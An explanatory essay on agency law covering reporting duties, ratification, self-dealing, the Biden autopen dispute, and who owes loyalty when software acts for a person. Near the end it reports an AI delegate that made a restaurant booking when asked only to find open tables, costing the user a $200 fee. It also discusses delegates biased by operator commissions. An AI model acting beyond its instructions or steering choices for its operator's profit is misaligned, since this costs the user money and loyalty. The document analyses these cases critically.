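An agent who makes a decision must ordinarily tell the principal about it. *Lord Eldon Redux* (Licht, 2017) traces accountability and fiduciary loyalty to the problem that delegates know things their principals don't. Most reporting rules assume the principal can read what the agent sends. If the widow's daughter stops paying the college fees, she may never have to explain why, because her mother can no longer ask and the grandson has no right under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act to demand the accounts from her.

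### What to tell the principal, and when

| What the delegate provides | When | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the principal needs in order to decide | Before anyone acts | Restatement section 8.11 |
| Notice of what the delegate has done | Straight afterwards, while the principal can still object | Restatement section 8.11 |
| An account of money and property | Periodically, on request or at the end of the job | Restatement section 8.12; German section 666; Uniform Trust Code section 813 |
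| A record | Continuously, in case someone entitled to see it asks | Uniform Power of Attorney Act section 114 |

Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give her principal facts that he would want or that are material to her duties. Forgetting to pass something on can hurt him more than she expects. DeMott explains that the law treats a principal as knowing what his agent has learned if it is material to her job. If a hotel tells the consultant's assistant on Tuesday that his deposit becomes non-refundable on Friday, the consultant can't easily argue the following week that he didn't know.

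The facts an agent must report include her own conduct. In the Yahoo case, the Delaware court thought that the chief executive might also have breached her duty by not telling the board about changes to her deputy's pay package. An agent who quits must also tell her principal, who will otherwise assume that she is still watching the deadlines. In *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), a death row prisoner's lawyers abandoned him without telling him, and nobody filed his appeal in time. The Supreme Court refused to hold him responsible for their failure.

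An agent need not disclose facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, such as the duty to keep another client's confidences. A principal can also decline certain kinds of information, though company directors have less freedom to do this because they themselves owe duties to the company.

Section 8.11 sets no deadline in hours for an agent's report. California Civil Code's *Agent to use ordinary diligence to keep principal informed* doesn't either, though it requires ordinary diligence in telling the principal what the agent has done. The sensible deadline depends on what the principal could still do about the agent's action. If the hotel allows free cancellation until noon, the principal can use a message sent at nine but not one sent at two. A paid stationery bill can wait for Friday's report, especially since every notice takes some of the principal's attention.

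Accounts are mainly about money. Section 8.12 requires an agent to keep and provide accounts of what she receives and pays out for her principal. She must also keep his property separate from hers and everyone else's, which makes the accounts much easier to check. Section 666 of the German Civil Code, under *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, requires an agent to make necessary reports, to say how the job stands whenever the principal asks, and to account for it when she has finished. Under section 667, she must also hand over everything she obtained through the job. If she spent any of his money on herself, she owes interest under section 668 from the day she spent it.

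Most American states set a more detailed timetable for trustees. Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code, another of the uniform law commissioners' model statutes, requires a trustee to keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed and to answer reasonable requests promptly. A new trustee must contact them within 60 days. At least once a year, the trustee must send a report to everyone who receives or could receive payments, listing the trust's property, debts, income and spending, and the trustee's fee. The official comment adds that a trustee may have to warn beneficiaries before selling land or a family business, because these are hard to value or replace. Beneficiaries can't order the trustee to keep the property, but a warning lets them go to court before it is sold.

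Writing a candid report benefits the trustee because, under section 1005, a beneficiary has only one year to sue after receiving a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and states the time limit. The year does not start if the trustee mentions a bad investment only in a footnote that nobody could understand.

The holder of a power of attorney has to keep a record of every receipt, payment and transaction, but can usually leave it in a drawer. Section 114, in the version in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Agent's duties*, requires her to disclose it only if a court orders her to or if one of these asks:

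- the principal
- a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for the principal
- a government agency with authority to protect the principal's welfare
- after the principal's death, whoever represents or succeeds to the estate

She then has 30 days to comply. If she explains in writing why she needs longer, she has another 30.

Years can pass before anyone on this list asks. In a New Mexico case on NMOneSource, a daughter had acted for her mother for about five years under a power of attorney signed in 2000. The mother died in 2005, and about three years later the representative of her estate sued, alleging that the daughter had taken significant sums for herself. Before trial the daughter produced an accounting of about 200 pages. By then some of the transactions could have been eight years old, and the mother, who knew best whether she had agreed to them, could no longer be asked.

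### The letter in the post

In one of DeMott's examples, a literary agent signs a contract while a letter from the author expanding her authority is still in the post. Suppose the agent has been allowed to sell only American rights, and the letter adds translation rights. She signs with a German publisher for €20,000 on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Wednesday.

The agent had no actual authority on Tuesday because she couldn't base a belief about the author's wishes on a letter she hadn't read. The letter said the author wanted exactly this kind of deal, but she was only guessing. The author probably won't mind, but the publisher might if it has found a cheaper book by Wednesday and wants to get out of the deal.

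The author can fix this by *ratification*, which means affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes this definition from section 4.01. The author's letter can't ratify the German contract, because she wrote it before the contract existed. She has to learn what the agent signed and then agree to it.

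Until she does, she can disown the first contract if another German publisher offers €30,000 on Thursday, or approve it if nobody does. DeMott, in *Ratification*, compares this to holding an option, and legal systems differ on how far to protect the other side. Under American law, the publisher could withdraw at any time before she ratified, but under English law her approval would take effect from Tuesday and override the withdrawal. She usually can't approve only the parts she likes, such as the advance but not the clause on her next book, though Dutch law sometimes allows this. If she approves the contract, she also becomes responsible for anything untrue the agent told the publisher to get it.

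### How much the principal must know

Ratification requires more specific consent than ordinary authority does. A principal can tell an agent to handle all his business without knowing what she will sign, but he must know the material facts to ratify something she has already done without authority. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge of all relevant events.

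*Siener v. Zeff* (2008) shows why courts are careful about treating a client's later conduct as approval. A lawyer in Colorado settled his client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had approved the settlement by taking the fund's money. The appeal court held that his actions did not clearly amount to ratification. The fund had not told him in its paperwork that accepting the money would end his claim against the driver, which may have been worth much more.

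Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts can escape the ratification only if he was unaware that he lacked them. An employer who writes "all approved" on a report he knows he hasn't opened has a much weaker excuse.

Approval normally also releases the agent from liability to the principal. If the consultant ratifies an unauthorised booking, he gives up his claim against his assistant for making it. American law makes an exception for a principal who had to approve to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends her principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent liable.

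The principal also needs the legal capacity to approve. In the United States he needs it only when he ratifies, while English law requires that he also had it when the agent acted. If the widow's daughter sent the grandson his $50 without an express grant, her mother can't ratify the present under either rule because she now has advanced dementia, even though she might gladly have approved it two years ago.

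### When silence counts as approval

A principal does not approve an agent's act merely by learning of it and saying nothing, even if he knows all the facts. According to DeMott, silence can amount to approval if the principal's past dealings with the same outsider make it look like agreement, or if he keeps the benefit of the deal. South African courts are especially cautious and treat conduct as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

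Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes, cites a 1959 decision for the rule that a principal needs the same knowledge whether he approves in words or by implication. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *King v. Rea* (1889), a man returned on June 1 to find that his brother had made a deal in his name. The jury had to consider whether, by September 10, he had learned all the facts, or at least enough that he should have found out the rest. The court also required circumstances in which a person who objected would naturally have spoken up.

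A principal's silence after an agent's report can count as approval and leave the principal with a loss. In an older case reproduced by Syfert, an agent wrote to the defendant about a purchase made for him. The goods had probably already been lost when the letter arrived. He didn't answer, and the court took this as approval, so he had owned the goods when they were lost. If his silence hadn't counted as approval, he could have waited to see whether a purchase turned out well before deciding if it was his.

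German law lets outsiders end the uncertainty. The publisher can demand that the author say whether she approves the contract, and if she doesn't answer within two weeks, her silence counts as refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated silence after such a request as approval, but a later version reversed this. Refusal seems the better default for an unauthorised contract, because the publisher then knows to look for another book, and the author doesn't acquire obligations by missing an email.

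### How tolerated departures become permission

Ratification deals with one past act, but repeated approval can also change what the agent may do next time. Under comment e to section 2.02, it is relevant whether the principal knew of earlier similar actions and acquiesced in them.

Suppose the consultant has told his assistant never to commit him to more than $5,000 without asking. In March she books a venue for $5,300 and lists it in her Friday report. In June she spends $5,800, and in September $6,400. He never objects. If he read those reports, she could reasonably believe in November that she can spend $6,000 without asking, but not $15,000.

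But he may not have read them. In that case she can't infer what he wants from his silence, and the comment requires that he *knew*. A brokerage firm can have a supervisor approve each discretionary order, but this assistant has only an employer who may not open an attachment. If he replied with a question about the September venue, he has seen the attachment. If the booking was on line 43 of 60, with no mention of the limit, she has little reason to think he noticed that she had exceeded it. Assuming that he did also gives her more freedom, which is a reason to distrust the assumption.

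Small steps make this worse, because $6,400 looks like a modest increase on $5,800 even though it is 28 percent above the limit he set. She could settle the matter with one sentence at the top of the report: "The venue was $1,400 over your limit; should I work to $7,000 from now on?" He can protect himself just as easily by answering, "Fine this time, but ask me first," which approves the booking without changing the limit.

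A hotel that has sent him three bills above his assistant's limit, and been paid promptly each time, may also reasonably believe that he accepts her bookings. He could then be bound by a fourth booking even if he never meant to raise her limit.

### The autopen dispute

Inattention is easy to correct when the employer is in the next room, but it is much harder to establish years later whether someone made a decision or his staff made it for him. The Justice Department advised in 2005 that a president may have a subordinate put his signature on a bill, but may not delegate the decision to sign it. The 2025 dispute over President Biden's use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, was therefore mostly about who had made the decisions, especially on pardons and commutations (shortened sentences) in his last weeks in office.

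White House emails show how aides handled President Biden's clemency decisions, which he gave orally in meetings. Aides wrote accounts of those meetings, which they called "blurbs", according to New York Times reporting quoted in a letter from the office of Sen. Ted Cruz, a Republican. The staff secretary, Stefanie Feldman, wanted such an account before she had the autopen produce the clemency warrants. The Federalist's *Multiple Pardons Granted by Autopen Without Biden Approving Recipients, Staff Admit* (2025) quotes the Times's account of one evening. An assistant sought approval from the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his deputy Bruce Reed, then sent the final version of the blurb to Feldman at 10:28 p.m., copying many of the people who had been at the meeting. Three minutes later Zients replied to everyone, approving the use of the autopen for the pardons listed.

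In October 2025, after 14 interviews and depositions, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee reported that aides had exercised presidential authority, or helped others to, without Biden's direct authorisation (Office of Rep. James Comer, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency*, 2025). It also found poor control of the binder that held his decisions, and cases with no clear record of his approval, including some of the final pardons. Comer, the committee's chairman, called actions that staff performed and signed by autopen "null and void" and asked the Justice Department to review them. Three aides, including Biden's doctor, had declined to answer questions, citing the Fifth Amendment.

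Biden had already responded in a Times interview that July. Oppenheim (2025), in *'They're liars': Biden blasts Trump, GOP over autopen criticism*, reports that Biden said he had made every clemency decision himself. He and his aides explained that for some large batches he had approved the categories and standards without reviewing each person individually.

*Read the report* (Associated Press, 2025) noted that the committee had produced no concrete evidence that aides conspired to act without Biden's knowledge, or that he was unaware of pardons, laws or orders signed in his name. The committee's complaint about the paperwork has more support. Cruz's letter quotes an official who wrote that the president "doesn't review the warrants" and asked how to handle questions about whether he had approved them. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*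 (Schemmel, 2026) reports internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney.

The emails are good evidence that staff had a procedure and meant to record the president's decisions. Copying the account to people who had been in the room also made it riskier to invent a decision. But in the steps made public, nobody sent the account back to Biden for confirmation, so proof of what he said depends on him and his aides. The Federalist concludes that there is no tangible proof he approved anything. That fairly describes a gap in the record, but the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that he made no decision, which is what the committee would need to establish to support its claim that the actions are invalid.

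When a president decides to release everyone who meets a description, his staff end up choosing some of the people unless the description of offence and sentence is precise enough that they only have to check the files. In private agency law, a principal could resolve doubts about those choices by ratifying the list afterwards. Biden's July 2025 interview could serve as evidence of what he had decided, but it could not ratify the list because he no longer held the pardon power.

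President Trump later announced that he was terminating Biden actions signed by autopen, and the House Oversight Committee's chairman welcomed this in *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*. The criminal inquiry seems to have produced no result, though its status is disputed. In March 2026, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited a source who said prosecutors had closed it. FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) reported that the US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, had responded that her department could not comment on ongoing investigations. Biden could have prevented much of the argument by initialling each list of names, or each set of criteria, on the night he approved it.

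### When the principal cannot read the report

None of this helps a principal with advanced dementia. The widow's daughter could send her mother a perfect account every month and nobody would check it. Whitton cites the legal scholar Karen Boxx, who argues that agents need clear duties because an incapacitated principal can no longer monitor them. But someone also has to notice when an agent breaks those duties.

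In England and Wales, an official called the Public Guardian supervises deputies under the Mental Capacity Act. The Court of Protection appoints deputies for people who have lost capacity without having signed a suitable power of attorney. A deputy usually has to report every year, and the Public Guardian can send someone to visit. In 2025 the standard charge for supervision was £320 a year. Attorneys whom people chose for themselves don't routinely send in accounts. The Public Guardian registers their powers of attorney and looks into complaints, and the court can order them to produce their records, but someone has to report a concern first.

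In American law, a conservator, whom a court appoints to manage an incapacitated person's property, answers to that court. Colorado's code covers the conservator's bond, inventory, financial plan and reports, and the appointment of a monitor. In 2018 the Senate's Special Committee on Aging reported that about 1.3 million American adults were under guardianship, with some $50 billion in assets. It also found that few states could provide accurate or detailed data on their cases, so it is hard to know how closely courts read the reports they require.

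A family that uses a power of attorney to avoid a guardianship gives up the court supervision that comes with one, so the agent does not routinely submit her accounts to a court. Section 116 of the Uniform Act lets certain people, including the principal's descendants and caregivers, ask a court to review the agent's conduct. The widow's son could do this if he suspected his sister of misusing the money, but without the right to see her records, he might have little basis for suspicion.

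The disclosure rule in section 114 applies only if the power of attorney doesn't provide otherwise, so the widow could have required her daughter to send a yearly account to her son or to an accountant. The son would probably read it closely and wouldn't charge, but he stands to inherit. An accountant would be more neutral but would charge a fee. Either could see from the bank statements that the college payments stopped in September. To show that she had considered what her mother wanted, the daughter would need to have written down her reasons when she made the decision.

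## Conflicts of interest, and who owes loyalty when the delegate is software

An accountant checking the daughter's records would look most closely at any payments to her. Such payments may be *self-dealing*, which means using power held for the principal in a transaction in which the delegate has a personal stake. An agent who does this can breach her fiduciary duty even if the principal gets a good deal.

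### The giraffe

In another of DeMott's menagerie examples, the owner wants a giraffe, and his agent sells him one of her own without telling him whose it is. She has breached her duty even if the giraffe is healthy and the price is about what any dealer would have charged, because section 8.03 of the Restatement forbids an agent to deal with her principal as an adverse party in a transaction connected with her job.

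This can seem harsh when the owner asked for a giraffe and got one worth what he paid, but the agent had to settle more than the price. "Buy me a giraffe" leaves open the animal's age and temperament, and whether to wait until spring, when a zoo in the next state will be selling two. An agent with no giraffe would ask herself what he most likely meant, but one who spends $1,500 a month feeding a giraffe has an incentive to conclude that he wanted a full-grown male immediately, and she may sincerely believe it. A court can compare $60,000 with the market price, but it can't easily find out about the giraffes she never looked for.

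She can make the sale proper by getting his consent first. Under section 8.06 she must act in good faith, tell him the facts that would reasonably affect his judgment, and otherwise deal fairly with him. Those facts include who owns the giraffe and probably the zoo's plans for the spring. He can consent to this sale, or agree in advance to a specified type of transaction that he could expect in the ordinary course of her work, but he can't give her a general licence to be disloyal.

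If he learns the truth afterwards, he can return the giraffe and demand his money back, or keep it and claim her profit, which is $15,000 if she bought it for $45,000. A court may also make her give up some or all of her pay for the period she was disloyal. He doesn't have to prove a loss for any of this. If he did, an agent who charged the market price would owe nothing when caught, and so would have little reason to disclose anything.

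Payments from outsiders raise the same problem. If a hotel gives the consultant's assistant $300 for choosing it, section 8.02 bars her from keeping the money without his consent, even if she would have chosen that hotel anyway.

### Trading for the commission

A broker who manages a client's account and earns a commission on each trade has a personal stake in every decision to trade. The client knows and has agreed to this, so the commission itself does not breach the broker's duty. He breaches it when he trades in order to earn commissions, which lawyers call *churning*. Churning is hard to spot in any single trade, because there is nearly always some argument for selling one share and buying another.

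Suppose the account averages $100,000 and the broker charges 1 percent on each purchase and each sale. If he replaces the whole portfolio six times in a year, he buys $600,000 of shares, sells the same amount, and earns $12,000. The client's investments have to gain 12 percent before she makes anything. American regulators have generally treated annual purchases of six times the account's value, or annual costs above 20 percent of it, as signs of excessive trading. This account reaches the first threshold but not the second, so the judgment would depend largely on what the client wanted from her investments. Replacing the portfolio six times is much harder to defend for a retired teacher living on dividends than for someone who asked to speculate.

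To win a churning claim, a client generally has to show that her broker controlled the trading, traded excessively given her objectives, and either meant to defraud her or recklessly disregarded her interests. A broker who traded constantly because he believed he could beat the market may not have churned the account, but he may still have broken the rules on suitable trading.

Changing how a broker is paid can replace one conflict of interest with another. A broker who charges 1 percent of the account's value each year, instead of a commission on each trade, has no reason to trade too much, but he loses $500 a year if the client withdraws $50,000 to pay off her mortgage. Her agreement to either arrangement lets him earn money that way, but it doesn't permit him to put his earnings first when he decides what is good for her.

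### A stake without a person

*AI delegates*, AI systems that act, draft or reply for a particular person, now make similar choices. The industry calls them "AI agents", although whether they are agents in the legal sense is unsettled. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood has begun letting such systems trade and has launched a credit card for them, and Mastercard lets approved ones make card payments.

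An AI delegate has nothing of its own to sell, but the company that runs it may profit from what it recommends. Suppose the consultant asks a travel program, instead of a human assistant, to "find us somewhere for October." One suitable hotel costs $5,000 and pays the program's operator a 12 percent commission. Another, equally suitable, costs $4,600 and pays no commission. If he books the first on the program's recommendation, the operator earns $600 and he pays $400 more than he needed to. He is unlikely to notice, because $5,000 is a normal price for that hotel.

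The commission could have affected the result if the operator left the second hotel out of the search, ranked it lower, or trained the system on past bookings that favoured hotels paying commission. Perhaps nobody at the company decided to treat this customer badly. A human assistant who secretly took the $600 would owe it to the customer, so he might reasonably wonder who owes it to him when the assistant is software.

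### Why the software cannot owe it

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, posted in May 2026, DeMott regards an agentic AI system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and as the legal agent of neither. However much software can do without supervision, it has no legal capacity to consent to an agency, take on an agent's duties or answer for losses. Mik (2026), who reviews the article favorably in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, adds that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, not from computing power.

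Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reached much the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law in October 2026. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he regards "AI agent" as a technical label and argues that a system without legal personality can't give legal assent, hold property, act as a trustee or take on a fiduciary's obligations.

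Who owes loyalty affects the remedies available for the giraffe sale. A court could not order the travel program to hand over the $600, because the operator has it. The program also has no salary to forfeit. The operator could switch it off or retrain it, which might help the next customer but would not compensate this one.

A legislature could in theory give AI systems legal personality, as it has done for companies, and require each system to hold assets or insurance. Someone would then have to set the minimum amount. If an operator could put $10,000 into a legal shell and make that shell alone liable for millions of bookings, customers would be worse off than if they could sue the operator.

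DeMott and McCullagh's position on the software is therefore well supported, but it does not settle what people owe one another when they use it. A broker who lets a program choose his client's trades is still her fiduciary, and she can still complain about the commissions he earned. A trustee who adopts a program's recommendation without considering it may be exercising no more discretion than the trustees in *Turner v Turner*, who signed whatever the settlor gave them. The consultant's assistant, if he still had one, would be responsible for choosing his hotel even if she had used the travel program. She would not have engaged in self-dealing, since she received none of the commission, but she might have been careless if she never asked how a free program made its money.

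The consultant who uses the program directly has nobody like that on his side. If the program is simply his instrument, its maker looks like the maker of any other tool, who must supply something that works but owes him no loyalty. But unlike most tools, the program decides what he meant by "somewhere for October", and the law normally imposes a duty of loyalty on those who exercise that kind of discretion.

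Existing law may sometimes fill the gap, because a company can be an agent. An operator that agrees to book travel on a customer's behalf and follow his instructions resembles a travel agent more than a toolmaker. The customer would still have to show that the company agreed to act for him, which could be difficult if it only promised him access to software.

### Who could owe it instead

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai use agency law as a guide to designing AI agents. They find that computer scientists and lawyers have both thought hard about incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have given much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an AI delegate deals with.

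This approach allows a test that employers of human agents have never had. An engineer can give the travel program the same request twice, changing only which hotel pays the commission. If the recommendation follows the commission, the operator's stake is influencing how the program reads its instructions. No one can repeat the giraffe agent's week without her giraffe to make the same comparison. But a company that earns $600 from the bias may prefer not to run the test, and a design guide gives the consultant no grounds to sue.

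A 2026 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposes closing that gap by making developers and deployers fiduciaries. The operator could then not keep the $600 without the consultant's informed consent. If it did, he could claim the profit, like the menagerie owner. He would not have to prove that the commission had caused the recommendation, which would be nearly impossible from outside the company.

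Such a duty makes sense only where the company offers the system as acting for the user. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer, but the chatbot acts for the airline, and few passengers expect it to recommend a competitor. Even where the duty applies, one company could be serving both sides. If the consultant and the hotel negotiate through delegates run by the same operator, the operator owes loyalty to both a buyer who wants a lower price and a seller who wants a higher one. A human agent could do this only with informed consent from both. An operator with millions of customers would face this conflict constantly, and might have to keep the two sides' information strictly separate or decline to act for one of them.

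It also matters which company has the duty. Lange (August 2026) derives duties of the developer, which fits well when the developer also runs the delegate for the customer. But a developer that only licenses a model to a travel company never sees the consultant's request and earns no commission on his hotel. The travel company has the discretion and the conflict, so it seems the better candidate for a full duty of loyalty. The developer would more naturally owe duties about how it built and described the model, since the travel company can't easily discover a bias that came with the model.

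Greenwood (April 2026) proposes writing the duties into contracts. This avoids most of the argument about legal status, because a company can promise to be loyal whether or not its software is an agent. The travel operator could promise to ignore commissions when ranking hotels, to disclose any it receives, and to pay them to the customer. If it broke the last promise, the consultant could sue for $600 as an ordinary debt.

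Getting companies to agree is difficult. Greenwood looked at four providers' consumer terms and found that none accepted these duties. That is a small sample, and providers may well offer large companies better terms than they offer the public. But an individual customer can't negotiate, and he may not realize how much loyalty matters to him until he has paid for the wrong hotel. Contracts could work well for a bank buying thousands of licences, but a legal duty that companies can't leave out of their terms would be much more useful to the consultant.

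### Who pays for a mistake

A perfectly loyal delegate can still make a mistake, and outsiders may rely on it, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Another page on the airline's website explained that it did not give bereavement refunds after travel.

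Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood this to suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because otherwise customers could only bring a claim against a program that owns nothing.

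The tribunal did not need agency law to reach this result, and DeMott and Mik disagree about how useful it would be in such cases. According to Mik, DeMott thinks apparent authority could be a basis for liability when someone holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with others. The outsider can't see the tool's instructions or tell whether it is working properly, just as the supplier in Kleinberger's example could not see that Rachael had forbidden Sam to order batteries.

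Mik doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority fits software, for two reasons. If the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, so the doctrine adds nothing. The doctrine also requires an outsider to believe that one party is acting for another, and a customer talking to Amazon's shopping bot probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon itself. The tribunal likewise treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. Mik thinks the doctrine would fit even less well if the software worked invisibly in the background, or if two AI systems dealt only with each other.

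Mik's second point is convincing about company websites but weaker about personal delegates. A hotel that receives emails signed "AI assistant to" the consultant can easily tell the two apart. Apparent authority also has a limit, because the hotel must reasonably believe that the delegate has authority. Suppose the consultant asks for twenty bedrooms and his delegate orders forty. The hotel may well be entitled to rely on the order. If the delegate orders four thousand from a hotel with ninety, the hotel could not reasonably believe that the consultant wanted them. A court that treated the delegate as a tool would have to find that limit elsewhere, probably in the law of mistake.

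Treating software as an agent has another drawback. The law treats principals as knowing what their agents have learned, and DeMott points out that this rule could then cover the material facts a company's AI system had processed, which might simplify litigation by sparing the other side from proving what anyone at the company knew. Mik urges caution, because lawyers developed the rule for human memories and information in a neural network is difficult to extract. If the log shows that the delegate opened a hotel's message on Tuesday, it seems fair for a court to assume that the consultant knew its contents, but much less fair to assume that he knew everything the system could have inferred from ten thousand old emails.

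### Contracts made by machines

American legislators dealt with part of this long before AI delegates existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), drafted by the same commission as the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, has been adopted by every state except New York. Section 14 provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the programs did or reviewed the terms. Despite the name, the Act's commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, which is close to DeMott's view. The consultant therefore can't avoid the contract for the forty bedrooms merely by proving that he was asleep when his program booked them.

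Section 10(2) lets an individual avoid the effect of an error he made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must notify the other party promptly when he learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything he received, and not have benefited from what he received. If the consultant himself types 40 instead of 20 into the hotel's booking system, and it confirms without showing him a summary, he can probably cancel the extra rooms the next morning. The parties can't remove this right by agreement, which gives businesses a good reason to add a confirmation page.

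The section fits badly when his own delegate makes the error, because it covers an error "made by the individual" and he made none. He could argue that the program is only his tool, so its error is his own, as a typing error would be. That argument has some logic, but a court might answer that section 10(2) protects people who press the wrong key, and he didn't press any. A confirmation page may not help him either, since the hotel would still have given a chance to correct the error even if his delegate clicked through the page in a fraction of a second and no human used that chance.

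If section 10(2) doesn't apply, the outcome under section 10(3) generally depends on other law, including the law of mistake, and on any contract he has with the hotel. He would usually have to show more than his own error, such as that the hotel knew or should have known about it. That would be much easier to show if he had ordered four thousand bedrooms than if he had ordered forty.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, shows how awkward it can be to determine what a party knew when software made the trades. After a fault on a cryptocurrency platform, a trading program sold ether there for about 250 times its market price, and the platform's operator reversed the trades. The Court of Appeal held that the operator had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller knew of the buyers' mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software, and found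 no such knowledge. That approach works reasonably well for a program that follows fixed rules. It is much less helpful for an AI delegate that composes its own offers, because its developers may never have thought about the kind of deal it is making, such as a hotel booking.

McCullagh argues that if someone hacks or manipulates an AI system, the developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. The victim may struggle to prove that, because the intruder's crime makes it harder to show what caused the loss. According to Legal Theory Blog, McCullagh concludes that victims lack an adequate remedy and that legislators should consider strict liability, which does not depend on fault, or compulsory insurance.

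The European Union has gone some way towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can treat a security weakness as a defect. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but it does not by itself cover purely financial loss, such as the consultant's loss if a manipulated delegate sends his deposit to a thief.

### What the banks have decided

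While lawyers argue about the status of software agents, banks have been using their customer agreements to settle who pays. Citi (2026) added a section on third-party "AI Agents" to its online user agreement in November 2026. Its very broad definition includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" for a customer. Citi warns customers against using such software. If a customer gives the software his login details anyway, Citi treats everything it does as authorised by him.

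| Bank | Whom or what the terms cover | How the bank treats the resulting requests |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Third-party AI delegates, and anyone who obtains the login details through them | As authorised by the customer, even if they conflict with his instructions |
| Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) | Third-party AI tools | It may treat them as if they came directly from the customer |
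| Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* | Any third party with whom the customer shares his login | As his responsibility, even if the third party exceeds his authorisation |

Suppose the consultant tells his delegate to pay a $5,000 deposit and it pays $50,000. Under Citi's terms, the customer is responsible for monitoring the software and for any misreading of his instructions, except where applicable law provides otherwise. Citi does not have to investigate whether the software had authority. These terms protect the bank more than apparent authority would, because they apply even to a payment that should have made the bank suspicious.

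The Citizens Bank clause does not depend on whether the delegate is an AI system. If the software is only a tool, it may not be a "third party", but the company that runs it is one, and the customer has shared his login with that company. General wording written with a nephew or a bookkeeper in mind may therefore cover an AI delegate without amendment.

Federal law limits how much of a loss banks can pass on to customers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. If he gave someone his login details, that person's transfers don't ordinarily count as unauthorised, even if they go beyond his instructions, until he tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. On that point the banks' terms largely repeat the law. Citi's clause on leaked details is more doubtful, because a thief who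 steals a password from an AI company did not receive it from the customer, and consumers can't sign away the Act's protection. The consultant has less protection if he pays his hotels from a business account, because the Act covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

Several banks would rather keep other companies' AI agents out of customer accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, although customers can give some outside services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block them. Bank of America is limiting their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

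The banks have a stake in this too. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that AI delegates could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer who moved $40,000 from an account that pays no interest to one that pays 4 percent would gain $1,600 a year, and his bank would lose cheap funding. The security risk is real, and a bank with no such stake might well restrict access too. But a bank that blocks a program from moving the $40,000 resembles the broker who advises against paying off a mortgage. Customers have some reason to ask whether the bank made its rule so strict for security or to keep their deposits.

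Citi's new section does not apply to tools that Citi provides. That exemption doesn't make the bank responsible for the tools' mistakes, because another part of the agreement treats any access with the customer's login details as authorised. Such a tool would also involve a conflict of interest, because Citi profits when the $40,000 stays where it is.

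## Which conventions carry over to AI delegates

Under Citi's terms, a customer is responsible for almost everything an AI delegate does with his login details, so he has good reason to want it to follow the conventions human assistants follow. Those conventions developed among people who, unlike software, get tired, can lose their jobs, and can remember last year's booking without access to the record.

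### Finding a table and booking one

In 2026 the investor Jason Yeh wanted to know which restaurants had a table free for dinner, and asked an AI delegate called Instinct to look. Instinct went ahead and made a booking, and he ended up with a $200 charge for cancelling it. In the Fortune opinion article *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) recounts the case from a Forbes report.

A human assistant could have made the same mistake. A request like "Find us somewhere for October" might well include making the booking. But someone who asks which tables are open usually wants to choose one himself, and Yeh could probably have answered a question within minutes. If there had been no cancellation fee, a delegate would have had more reason to think Yeh wouldn't mind.

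Riedl and Desai think that training language models to be helpful, honest and harmless has also made them better at working out what a request leaves unsaid. Unusual circumstances are harder to handle. "Buy eggs at the best price" is normally a sensible instruction, but during a bird flu outbreak the delegate may have to choose between paying a very high price and buying no eggs. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs.

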